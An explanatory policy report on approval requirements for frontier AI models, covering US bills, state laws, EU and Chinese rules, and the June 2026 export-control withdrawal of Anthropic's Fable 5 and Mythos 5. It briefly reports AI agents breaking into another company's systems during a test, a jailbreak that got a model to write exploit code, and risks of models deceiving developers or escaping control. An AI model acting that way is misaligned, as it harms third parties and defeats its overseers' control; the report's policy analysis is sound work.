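# Safety Approval Requirements for Frontier AI Developers

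## What is a safety approval requirement for frontier AI?

A safety approval requirement for frontier AI is a rule that bars a company from taking a certain step with one of its most capable AI models, usually releasing it, until an outside body approves. Drug makers and nuclear plant builders already work under similar rules. US legislators have proposed them for AI since 2023, but as of December 2026 Congress had not enacted any.

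A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day, a single system that can write, program and reason about almost any subject. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) adds that such models are expensive to develop, can be used for harm as well as good, and pose risks to society as a whole. Laws need a more precise definition, and often use the amount of computation that goes into training. The usual threshold is 10²⁶ operations, or a hundred trillion trillion arithmetic steps. In this report, a frontier developer is a company that can afford training on that scale. There are few of them, and the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Some proposals cover only developers above a certain size. Anthropic's policy framework of June 2026, for example, applies only to developers that build very large models and have either yearly AI revenue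 above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

Where no law intervenes, the developer decides for itself when a model is safe enough to release. At a Senate hearing in May 2023 (*Senate Hearing 118-037*), Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the company spent more than six months after training GPT-4 looking for harms, addressing them and "deciding also what the standards were going to be". OpenAI therefore both set the standards and judged whether its model met them. Developers have since put such standards in writing. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework list dangerous capabilities to test for, such as help with biological weapons, and the safeguards that a model with those capabilities needs, but each company can rewrite its own policy.

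Outsiders can review frontier models with the developer's consent. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, offered a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", including desks, badges and laptops, and Altman quickly made the same commitment, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. The US government also reviews new models under an executive order of 2 June 2026, which expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing. Altman confirmed to Axios, in *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), that officials had reviewed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and that the process was voluntary, adding "But we of course did it." Formally, the developer still has the final say, but the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, calls the government's review voluntary in name only.

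### Five choices that define a scheme

Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as a system in which a regulator makes a firm test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the firm may go on to the next step. Many rules require only the testing. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since revoked, made developers report certain test results to the government but gave no official a veto based on them.

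Schemes that fit this definition can differ widely, mainly in what triggers the rule, what evidence the developer must produce, who evaluates that evidence, which side bears the burden of proof, and what happens if the evaluator never responds.

The trigger for approval can be training, release, use inside the company, or a jump in what a model can do. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by the campaign group ControlAI, would require a developer to get a licence before training a model with more than 10²⁵ operations. Most bills start at release. For example, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, which five senators introduced in the U.S. Congress in December 2024, applies when a developer gives anyone outside its own custody access to a model. A rule that applies only at release does not cover internal use, which can also cause harm. In July 2026,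 during an internal test, hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that act without step-by-step supervision) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI failed to notice for a week, according to a letter by ten House members that ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Lawmakers Press House Leaders on AI Risks* summarises.

An approval requirement also has to specify which models it covers. Altman told the senators in 2023 that a compute threshold would be easiest to write, though it would have to change as training became more efficient. He said he would prefer capability thresholds, which are harder to define but more accurate.

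The simplest way to provide evidence is for the developer to run a test that the government has designed, as the 2024 bill proposed. That test would have measured how much a model adds to the threat a person could pose without it, and only for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. A model prone to escaping its developer's control could have passed if it did not add to those threats. A regulator can also ask for more than test scores. Gary Marcus, a professor who testified beside Altman, wanted developers to present qualified outside scientists with a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for its intended use. A third option is for the regulator to examine the model itself. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in November 2026, would require developers to give the National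 Security Agency (NSA) access to each covered model, as MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports.

Proposals assign the decision to an official in the Commerce Department (the 2024 bill), an intelligence agency (Gottheimer and Lawler), a bipartisan commission (ControlAI), or a federal court (a draft bill that Anthropic shared with members of Congress in 2026). Anthropic's choice of a court matters mainly because it comes with a different burden of proof. In an ordinary approval scheme, the developer must show that its model is safe. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that a model creates a foreseeable, near-term risk of damage above $1 billion or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape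 from its developer's control. In cases of doubt, the model would therefore stay on the market, whereas an ordinary scheme would keep it off. The 2024 bill falls between the two, since the official had to find that the developer had not sufficiently mitigated the risks, but could demand further materials and did not need a judge's permission.

If the law doesn't specify what happens when a regulator misses its deadline, an understaffed regulator can block a model by not reviewing it. The American AI Security Act deals with this by letting the developer release the model if the government doesn't finish its review in time. This rule, called deemed approval, shifts the burden of delay from the developer to the regulator, and to the public if the model turns out to be dangerous.

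### From disclosure to a licence

Rules on frontier AI also differ in legal force. The weakest only require a developer to publish information, and slightly stronger ones require it to notify an agency. Under a notice-and-objection rule, the developer gives notice and may proceed unless the regulator objects in time. Under an emergency-order rule, a model is unrestricted until an official finds a grave and near danger. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill of 2026, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies. An approval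 rule bars a developer from releasing a model until the regulator approves it. The strongest rule requires the developer itself to hold a licence to do this kind of work.

Suppose a developer has finished its own tests and has a model ready for release on 1 March. It files whatever the law requires that day, and the regulator accepts the papers at once. The waiting periods below come from the 2024 bill, which allows 90 days for a review plus 5 to announce the result, and the American AI Security Act, which allows 30 days with one possible extension of 30. The day of filing counts as the first day.

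| Type of rule | Earliest lawful release | What could change the date |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | 1 March | Nothing, once the developer has published the required documents |
| Notice | 1 March | A waiting period, if the law sets one |
| Notice and objection, with a ban on release during the review | 4 June | An objection, or an early all-clear |
| Emergency order | 1 March | An order, before or after release |
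| Approval, with deemed approval | 31 March, or 30 April after an extension | Early clearance, or recommendations that the developer has not carried out |
| Approval, without deemed approval | No fixed date | The regulator's decision, whenever it comes |
| Licence for the developer | 1 March with a licence, never without one | Loss of the licence, or a separate approval for each model |

The 4 June date assumes that a developer could not release a model during the review, which the 2024 bill did not quite establish. The bill outlawed deploying models that the official had already prohibited, but it did not expressly ban release while a review was under way. A developer could have run the required test, sent its notice and released the model on 1 March, and the official could have prohibited it as late as 3 June. That might be tolerable for a model that people use through the company's own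 servers, since the company can cut off access. If the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which anyone can copy), a prohibition in June comes too late to do much. The bill let the commerce secretary set timelines by regulation, which might have closed the gap. The 90 days also ran from the day the official accepted the notice, so slow paperwork would have pushed the review deadline back.

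The table also shows that a rule's legal force doesn't determine how long it delays release. A developer can release the model more than two months earlier under the approval rule with a 30-day clock than under the notice-and-objection rule with a 90-day clock. A licence may add no delay after 1 March, because the developer did its waiting earlier. Under ControlAI's scheme, a developer without a training licence would have broken the law by training the model, months before it had anything to release.

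A law can require approval at more than one stage. The bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026 would require government authorization to develop qualifying advanced models and then approval to deploy them, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Under the bill, a new federal department could also order a dangerous system disconnected from the internet, modified or disabled.

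### The proposals of 2023 and 2024

Calls for a licensing agency reached a wide public on 16 May 2023, at the Senate hearing where Altman and Marcus testified. Senator Lindsey Graham compared AI to nuclear power, where nobody may build a plant without a licence, and asked whether AI tools should need one too. Altman said yes. He later proposed an agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could withdraw the licence. He also called for audits by independent experts and specific tests that a model must pass before deployment, including one for whether it can copy itself and escape. He said the scheme was for the much more powerful models he expected, not those of 2023. Marcus asked for a safety review like the one for new drugs, and an agency with power to recall products after release. Christina Montgomery of IBM disagreed about the agency and wanted existing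 regulators to police particular uses of AI, though she allowed that some tools might need a licence. Senator Chris Coons replied that those regulators lacked resources and powers, and she conceded the point.

Several senators from both parties liked the idea. On 8 September 2023, Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, announced a framework for a law (Inside Privacy, *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation*, 2023). According to the summary from Blumenthal's office, companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, would have to register with an independent oversight body. To get a licence, they would need programmes for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and incident reporting. The body could audit applicants, and its staff would work under strict conflict-of-interest rules. The one-page outline did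 not specify what counted as adequate testing or how long the body could take.

The 2024 bill was narrower and much more exact. Mitt Romney introduced it on 19 December with Jack Reed, Jerry Moran, Angus King and Maggie Hassan. It dropped company licensing and proposed a new office in the Commerce Department, with an authorized budget of $50 million. The office could have reviewed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and prohibited the deployment of those whose risks the developer had not sufficiently mitigated. A developer could have asked for a second review and appealed to the commerce secretary. Anyone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model would have faced up to ten years in prison, and other breaches would have carried fines of up to $1 million a day. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended a few weeks later.

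By then Sam Altman, the industry's most prominent supporter of licensing, was changing his mind. At a Senate hearing in May 2025 he said that prior government approval of models would be "disastrous" (Tech Brew, *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate*, 2025). In June 2026 he asked Congress to fund government testing of models without making approval a condition of release (The Next Web, *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*).

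### The basic case for and against

Supporters of approval argue that some AI harms could not be undone. Most products can go on sale first and face lawsuits later because courts can order compensation and companies can recall what they sold. Those remedies could not reverse an engineered epidemic or recover a model whose weights have spread across the internet, and a fine of any size would not help if the company could not pay for the damage. ControlAI goes further and argues that advanced AI could cause human extinction, citing warnings from the heads of AI companies. Those warnings are opinions about the future, but the case for approval does not depend on them, because a much smaller disaster would also be impossible to undo. Supporters can add Carpenter and Ezell's point about incentives. A regulator usually sets a higher bar than a firm would set for itself, so a firm that needs approval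 has reason to test more, and to behave well because its next product will need approval too.

Opponents answer that a veto would cause problems and may not improve safety much. The most obvious problem is delay, and Altman said "disastrous" when asked how such a process would help the United States win a global race. Another is regulatory capture, because the people best able to judge a frontier model tend to work for the companies that build them, and large developers can afford a licence more easily than newcomers. The 2023 framework evidently takes this danger seriously, since it includes conflict-of-interest rules. The objection that seems hardest to meet concerns the tests. Drug regulators know roughly what can go wrong with a new medicine and how to measure it, but nobody has a comparable list for a general-purpose model. Carpenter and Ezell take no side on whether approval is a good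 way to regulate in general, but they conclude that a simple copy of it would fit frontier AI badly, and that regulators should learn from other kinds of AI rules and from better testing methods as they go.

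## What must developers clear with an outside body today?

In September 2025 California became the first US state to pass a law on frontier AI safety, and New York and Illinois have since copied most of it. All three laws require developers to publish certain documents and report certain accidents, but none allows officials to keep a model off the market because it is dangerous.

### What the three states require before release

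California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It followed SB 1047, a stricter bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue, combined with that of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

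By the time it releases a new model, every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report with basic facts, such as the languages the model supports and its intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, the same thresholds as in Anthropic's draft bill. SB 53's list of causes is slightly longer because it also includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons and crimes such as theft that a model commits without human oversight. The developer makes these assessments itself, does not have to send anyone an advance copy, and can publish the report on the day it releases the model.

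A large developer must also publish a frontier AI framework, which explains how it identifies dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies, and how it reviews both when deciding whether to release a model. Anthropic and OpenAI already had policies like this. SB 53 gives them legal force, because the state can seek a penalty from a large developer that breaks its own framework. This is the closest the law comes to banning an unsafe release. If a company's framework promises not to release a model that could help someone build a biological weapon until certain safeguards are in place, releasing the model without them would be illegal. But the company can rewrite its framework. It has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and its reasons, so it could apparently weaken the promise, release the model, and justify the change up to a month later. Companies also have an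 incentive to keep their frameworks vague, because a precise one carries more legal risk.

The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company that counts as large. Only the state attorney general can sue for it, and the law provides for injunctions only to protect whistleblowers. The penalty clause names only large developers, so a smaller one that skips its transparency report seems to face no fine under this clause.

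SB 53 covers models a company uses internally, but again through reports. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, but the definition is narrow. An incident like the Hugging Face break-in that physically injures nobody and causes no catastrophic harm counts only if the model deceived its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

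New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) both take effect on 1 January 2027. They use California's definitions almost word for word but are somewhat stricter than California's law. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, and a repeat violation can cost up to $3 million. Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, describes the three laws as apparently coordinated and adds that President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws did not stop them.

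They also contain a rule that resembles a licence. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has a current disclosure statement on file with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Illinois has the same rule, run by its emergency management agency. The rule formally covers training as well as release, which goes further than anything in California's law. But under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the statement has to identify the company, its addresses, its main owners and three contacts, so a developer could meet the requirement while training a very dangerous model. The office can ask for further information and has broad power to write rules, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points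 out, so the filing could become more demanding. Turning it into a safety review would still be a stretch, because none of the required contents concern what a model can do.

### The ban that New York dropped

New York's legislature first passed a stronger 2025 bill, S. 6953-B. It would have barred large developers from releasing a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Developers would still have judged the risk themselves and released models without outside approval, and an attorney general who disagreed would have had to go to court. But the bill set a safety standard that developers had not written themselves, and none of the three state laws now has one.

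Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, but only after legislators agreed to change it. In her accompanying memorandum, which Davis Wright Tremaine quotes, she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". In March 2026 she signed a replacement that repealed the whole article and substituted one modelled on SB 53. The new article dropped the ban on unsafe release. It also dropped a yearly independent audit, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) lists among the duties in the version first signed. The test for coverage also changed. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains that the original applied to models whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million in computing,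 whereas the final text uses California's definitions.

Hochul's objection has some force against the ban in particular. Because the tests for general-purpose models are so unsettled, a developer could not have known before release whether a court would later call its risk unreasonable. Supporters of the ban could reply that courts already decide whether risks were unreasonable in ordinary negligence cases, without a statute that lists every danger. The final text avoids the question by requiring only that developers publish certain information and follow their own frameworks.

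### Auditors without a veto

Illinois will require independent safety audits of frontier models, an idea that New York dropped. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, as the first state law to mandate them. The duty begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

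The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the version the Senate passed, would require the developer to hire an outside auditor with expertise in frontier model safety each year. Neither could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee could not depend on the result. The auditor would see unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the law and any other materials it reasonably needs, though the developer could require on-site reading and restrict note-taking. The auditor would then report whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls. The developer would have 30 days after receiving the report to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

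The audit checks whether a developer does what its framework promises, which SB 53 leaves to the company's word. It does not check whether the promises are good enough, so a company with a weak framework could pass every year. Audits are also annual rather than tied to model releases. If a developer released a model in March 2028 and received its audit report on 1 December, the public might not read the findings until 31 December, when the model had been in use for nine months. An auditor who found serious failings could not halt anything. As Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains, only the state attorney general can enforce the law, with civil penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

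California has begun regulating AI auditors but does not require frontier developers to hire one. SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating independent evaluators. The law, like the federal FRONTIER Act, calls them independent verification organizations. The agency must consider their expertise and their independence from the companies they assess, and it must write procedures for suspending or removing them. It does not decide whether any model is safe. The chaptered text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), does not require anyone to hire an evaluator or undergo an audit as a condition of developing, deploying or operating a model. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary. A developer might still want an audit, because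 a court hearing a claim that its model caused harm must treat an audit to one of the identified standards as relevant, but not conclusive, evidence.

The second law imposes requirements on auditors. From 1 January 2029, anyone who sells or carries out an audit that a company needs to comply with California law on AI must first register with the same agency, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Registered auditors may not check their own work or look for a job with a company while auditing it. They may not assign anyone to an audit who held a relevant position at the company in the previous 12 months, and they must keep their records for 10 years. SB 53 requires no such audit, so AB 1405 will matter for frontier models mainly if California later adopts a duty like the one in Illinois.

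*Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes signs of a consensus among these laws, centred on developers implementing and publishing safety frameworks. Under that consensus, the company still decides whether to release a model.

### The European Union: release first, recall later

The EU's AI Act also lets developers release a model without prior approval, but it gives officials much more power afterwards. Its rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Every provider must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties. The Act presumes such risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers of these models must notify the European Commission,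 the EU's executive body, within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that they will. They must also test the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups parts of the Act with the California and New York laws as rules that require developers to assess and disclose risks. That is a roughly accurate description of what the three laws require before release. Companies that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice have also promised the Commission a safety report on each of their most powerful models, but they can release a model without waiting for the Commission to approve its report.

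Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, and a panel of scientific experts can alert it to a risk. Under Article 93 it can request that the provider reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses such a request faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined €300 million, roughly a hundred times the largest penalty for a single violation in New York or Illinois.

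The Commission must find such steps "necessary and appropriate", and the company can challenge the decision in the EU's courts. The Commission does not have to prove that a disaster is near or persuade a judge first. Both points give it more freedom than the Commerce Department would have under Anthropic's draft bill. But the process is likely to be slow. A case may pass through requests for documents, an evaluation, and what the Act calls a structured dialogue, in which the provider can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. Providers whose models were on the market before August 2025 also have until August 2027 to make them comply. A recall in the first few months would therefore be surprising. A recall would also come too late for a model whose weights the developer had already published, as would the prohibition in the 2024 Senate bill.

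### China: clearance before launch

China's system is the closest thing to an approval requirement now in force, although its rules call it filing. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services have applied since August 2023 to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. Under Article 17, a provider whose service could shape public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. Officials have interpreted this broadly enough to include general chatbots.

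The provider first tests its own model or hires someone to test it. The detailed criteria come from a document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024, and a similar national standard followed in November 2025. Under the 2024 criteria, reviewers check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data by hand, and at least 96% must be acceptable. The provider then builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and puts at least 1,000 of them to the model, which must give acceptable answers to at least 90%. On a separate set of questions, the model must refuse at least 95% of those it should not answer and no more than 5% of those it should. The 5% limit discourages companies from passing by making their chatbots refuse everything.

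The company files the results with the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. Provincial officials can run their own tests before they forward the file to the national regulator. If the regulator is satisfied, it adds the service to a public list and the company can launch. Baidu opened its chatbot Ernie Bot to the general public on 31 August 2023, when the first approvals came through. The regulator reported that 302 services had completed the process by the end of 2024, and 346 by the end of March 2025. An app that only calls a model already on the list goes through a simpler registration with the local office. Officials can order a provider that breaks the rules to suspend its service, and can fine it under China's cybersecurity and data laws.

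The criteria are mostly about content. The 2024 document lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight concern violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting subversion or secession, and nine concern discrimination. The rest cover commercial wrongs, such as stealing trade secrets, violations of individual rights, and inaccurate answers in specialised services. The list does not include weapons of mass destruction or a model escaping control. The document tells providers to pay attention to models that might deceive people or copy themselves, and to the misuse of AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons, but it sets no test for any of these. A model could therefore pass despite having dangerous knowledge of biology, or fail only because it discussed politics too freely. The filing requirement also applies only to public services, so a Chinese developer can train a model and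 use it internally without filing.

China's government has examined hundreds of AI services before launch while its industry has kept growing, which is some evidence that prior review can work. It is much weaker evidence that a regulator could judge catastrophic risk, because testing a model for a list of forbidden answers is far easier than testing its ability to help with an attack nobody has seen before.

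### The United Kingdom

Britain has no statute on frontier models. Its AI Security Institute, a government body that opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests leading models before release, but only by agreement with the developers, and it cannot stop a release. In July 2024 the government promised to legislate requirements for companies developing the most powerful models, but it has not done so.

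### The rules side by side

| Jurisdiction | Who is covered | Owed before release | Who may stop a model | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties on those with revenue above $500 million | Transparency report, by the day of release | Nobody | $1 million per violation |
| New York (RAISE Act, from January 2027) | As in California | Transparency report; large developers also file a disclosure statement | Nobody on safety grounds | $1 million, then $3 million |
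| Illinois (SB 315, from January 2027, audits from 2028) | As in California | As in New York | Nobody on safety grounds | $1 million, then $3 million |
| European Union (AI Act) | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties above 10²⁵ operations | Documentation, and notification for models with systemic risk | The Commission, after release | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
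| China (Interim Measures) | Providers of generative AI services to the public that could influence opinion | Security assessment and completed filing | The Cyberspace Administration, before or after launch | Suspension of the service, and fines under other laws |
| United Kingdom | Nobody, by statute | Nothing | Nobody under an AI law | None |

Of these jurisdictions, only China requires approval before release, and its review mainly covers the content a model generates. None of them requires a developer to get an outside body's finding that a frontier model poses no unacceptable risk of catastrophe before releasing it.

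## What happened when the US government blocked a model in June 2026?

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days after their release. With no AI safety statute to rely on, the department used export-control law, which governs what companies may send abroad. Access returned on 1 July, after Anthropic added a safeguard and accepted conditions.

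### From drug-style vetting to a voluntary review

The dispute grew out of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave it only to selected partners so they could repair important systems before attackers had similar tools. On 6 May, Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House National Economic Council, said officials were studying an executive order under which such models could be released only after being "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026).

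Others in the White House disagreed. The chief of staff, Susie Wiles, reportedly played down Hassett's comments. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, worried that even voluntary reviews might one day become mandatory, according to Tech Policy Press. President Trump put off signing the order on 21 May. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* reports that he said he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" over China.

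The president signed a voluntary version of the review on 2 June. Under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), the director of the NSA decides which models have advanced enough cyber capabilities to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to trusted partners. Section 3(c) disclaims mandatory licensing, but section 5(a), a standard clause, preserves agencies' existing powers. The agencies had 60 days to design the review, and more than seven weeks remained when Anthropic released its new models on 9 June.

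### The order of 12 June

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Fable went to the public with strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests for dangerous help with hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners for defensive work. Soon after the release, the government learned that researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, or way around Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

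Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the finding to US officials. According to Sacks, whose account appears in Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the administration then asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pull the model, and turned to export controls as a last resort when Anthropic refused. Sacks said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and said it had turned up a few minor flaws that were already known.

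The department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on a Friday, and Gizmodo reports that the company had less than ninety minutes to comply. It had to cut off access for every foreign national, in any country, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Automated work stopped mid-task, and some companies moved to rival models, including cheaper Chinese ones, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

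### How an export licence can work as a release ban

Commerce can require a licence before a company exports a controlled item. It usually does this through published regulations, but it can also send a company a private "is informed" letter that takes effect at once. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce has often used these letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China. Applying one to every foreign national was unprecedented. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls it the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model.

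In principle, the letter left Americans free to use the models. But under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. Anthropic therefore couldn't comply by blocking foreign internet addresses. It would have needed to know each user's citizenship, which it had no way to find out. Anthropic needed the department's permission to resume normal service, so this was in effect an approval requirement without deemed approval, imposed after release.

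It is doubtful that export law reaches this far. Fable's users send prompts and get replies, but never receive the model's weights or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which Commerce's export bureau explained that potential access to a technology is not a release of it. The bureau has also treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. Commerce could reply that a foreign rival can copy a model's abilities by asking it a huge number of questions and training on the answers, a practice Anthropic has complained about. The essay argues that this is unpersuasive because people can also reverse engineer ordinary software from its machine-readable code, yet export law does not treat sharing that code with a foreigner in the United States as an export.

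Rozenshtein sees a better argument for the government. Export rules define technology to include information needed to develop or use controlled items, so an answer that helps someone build a hacking tool might itself be an export. That would justify controls on particular answers, but a ban on all foreign use would also require showing that Anthropic's filters could not stop those answers, which the two sides disputed. He adds that in January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

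### The standard and the evidence

Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick relied mainly on a rule against exports that pose "an unacceptable risk" of military-intelligence use. That rule concerns specific countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Lutnick did not explain why it should cover a user from Canada, for example, or which military-intelligence uses he meant. He did not mention cybersecurity. He also cited a provision that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

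Neither provision specifies how safe a model must be. Anthropic's draft bill would have required the department to prove to a judge that there was a risk of large-scale harm, but the export rules did not require Lutnick to estimate any harm.

Little is known about the evidence. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence. It later tested other models on the tasks in the Amazon report. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. If that is right, blocking Fable denied attackers very little that they couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, and it is also the source for the claim that government testers found its safeguards "extraordinarily strong".

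The government's case looks stronger if we consider what officials could have known on 12 June. Anthropic says the underlying model finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Only the safeguards kept the public from using those abilities, and a hole in them might have been a sign of larger ones. A short pause to check would have been reasonable. It's harder to justify ordering a pause at ninety minutes' notice, on grounds that did not mention the actual concern.

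### What Anthropic could do about it

Anthropic could apply for a licence, ask Commerce to withdraw the letter, or sue. Under the export regulations, appeals generally go to the under secretary who runs the export bureau, and his own boss had sent the letter. The export statute also exempts most decisions under it from the usual court review of agency action, so a lawsuit would have had to rest on other grounds, such as a claim that Commerce had exceeded its legal powers. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that using a model through the cloud is not a release of technology.

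Anthropic negotiated, and on 26 June Commerce let a limited group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. Fable still needed approval from the Pentagon and the NSA, according to Axios. Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocked more harmless coding requests. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June. Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*).

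As conditions of the approval, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Commerce thus gained influence over Anthropic's future models, although the order had covered only two existing ones.

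### Congress asks for the rules

On 18 June two Democrats, Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu, and two Republicans, Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, sent Lutnick twelve questions. The letter, which the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), asked for:

- the legal basis for the order, and whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process for controls on emerging technology
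- the facts behind the finding of a military-intelligence risk, and the names of those who evaluated the model
- whether other models had the same abilities, and whether Commerce had judged them by the same standard
- when officials first raised their concerns with Anthropic, and whether it had a chance to fix the problem
- the criteria for restoring access, and who would decide
- whether other developers should expect similar letters.

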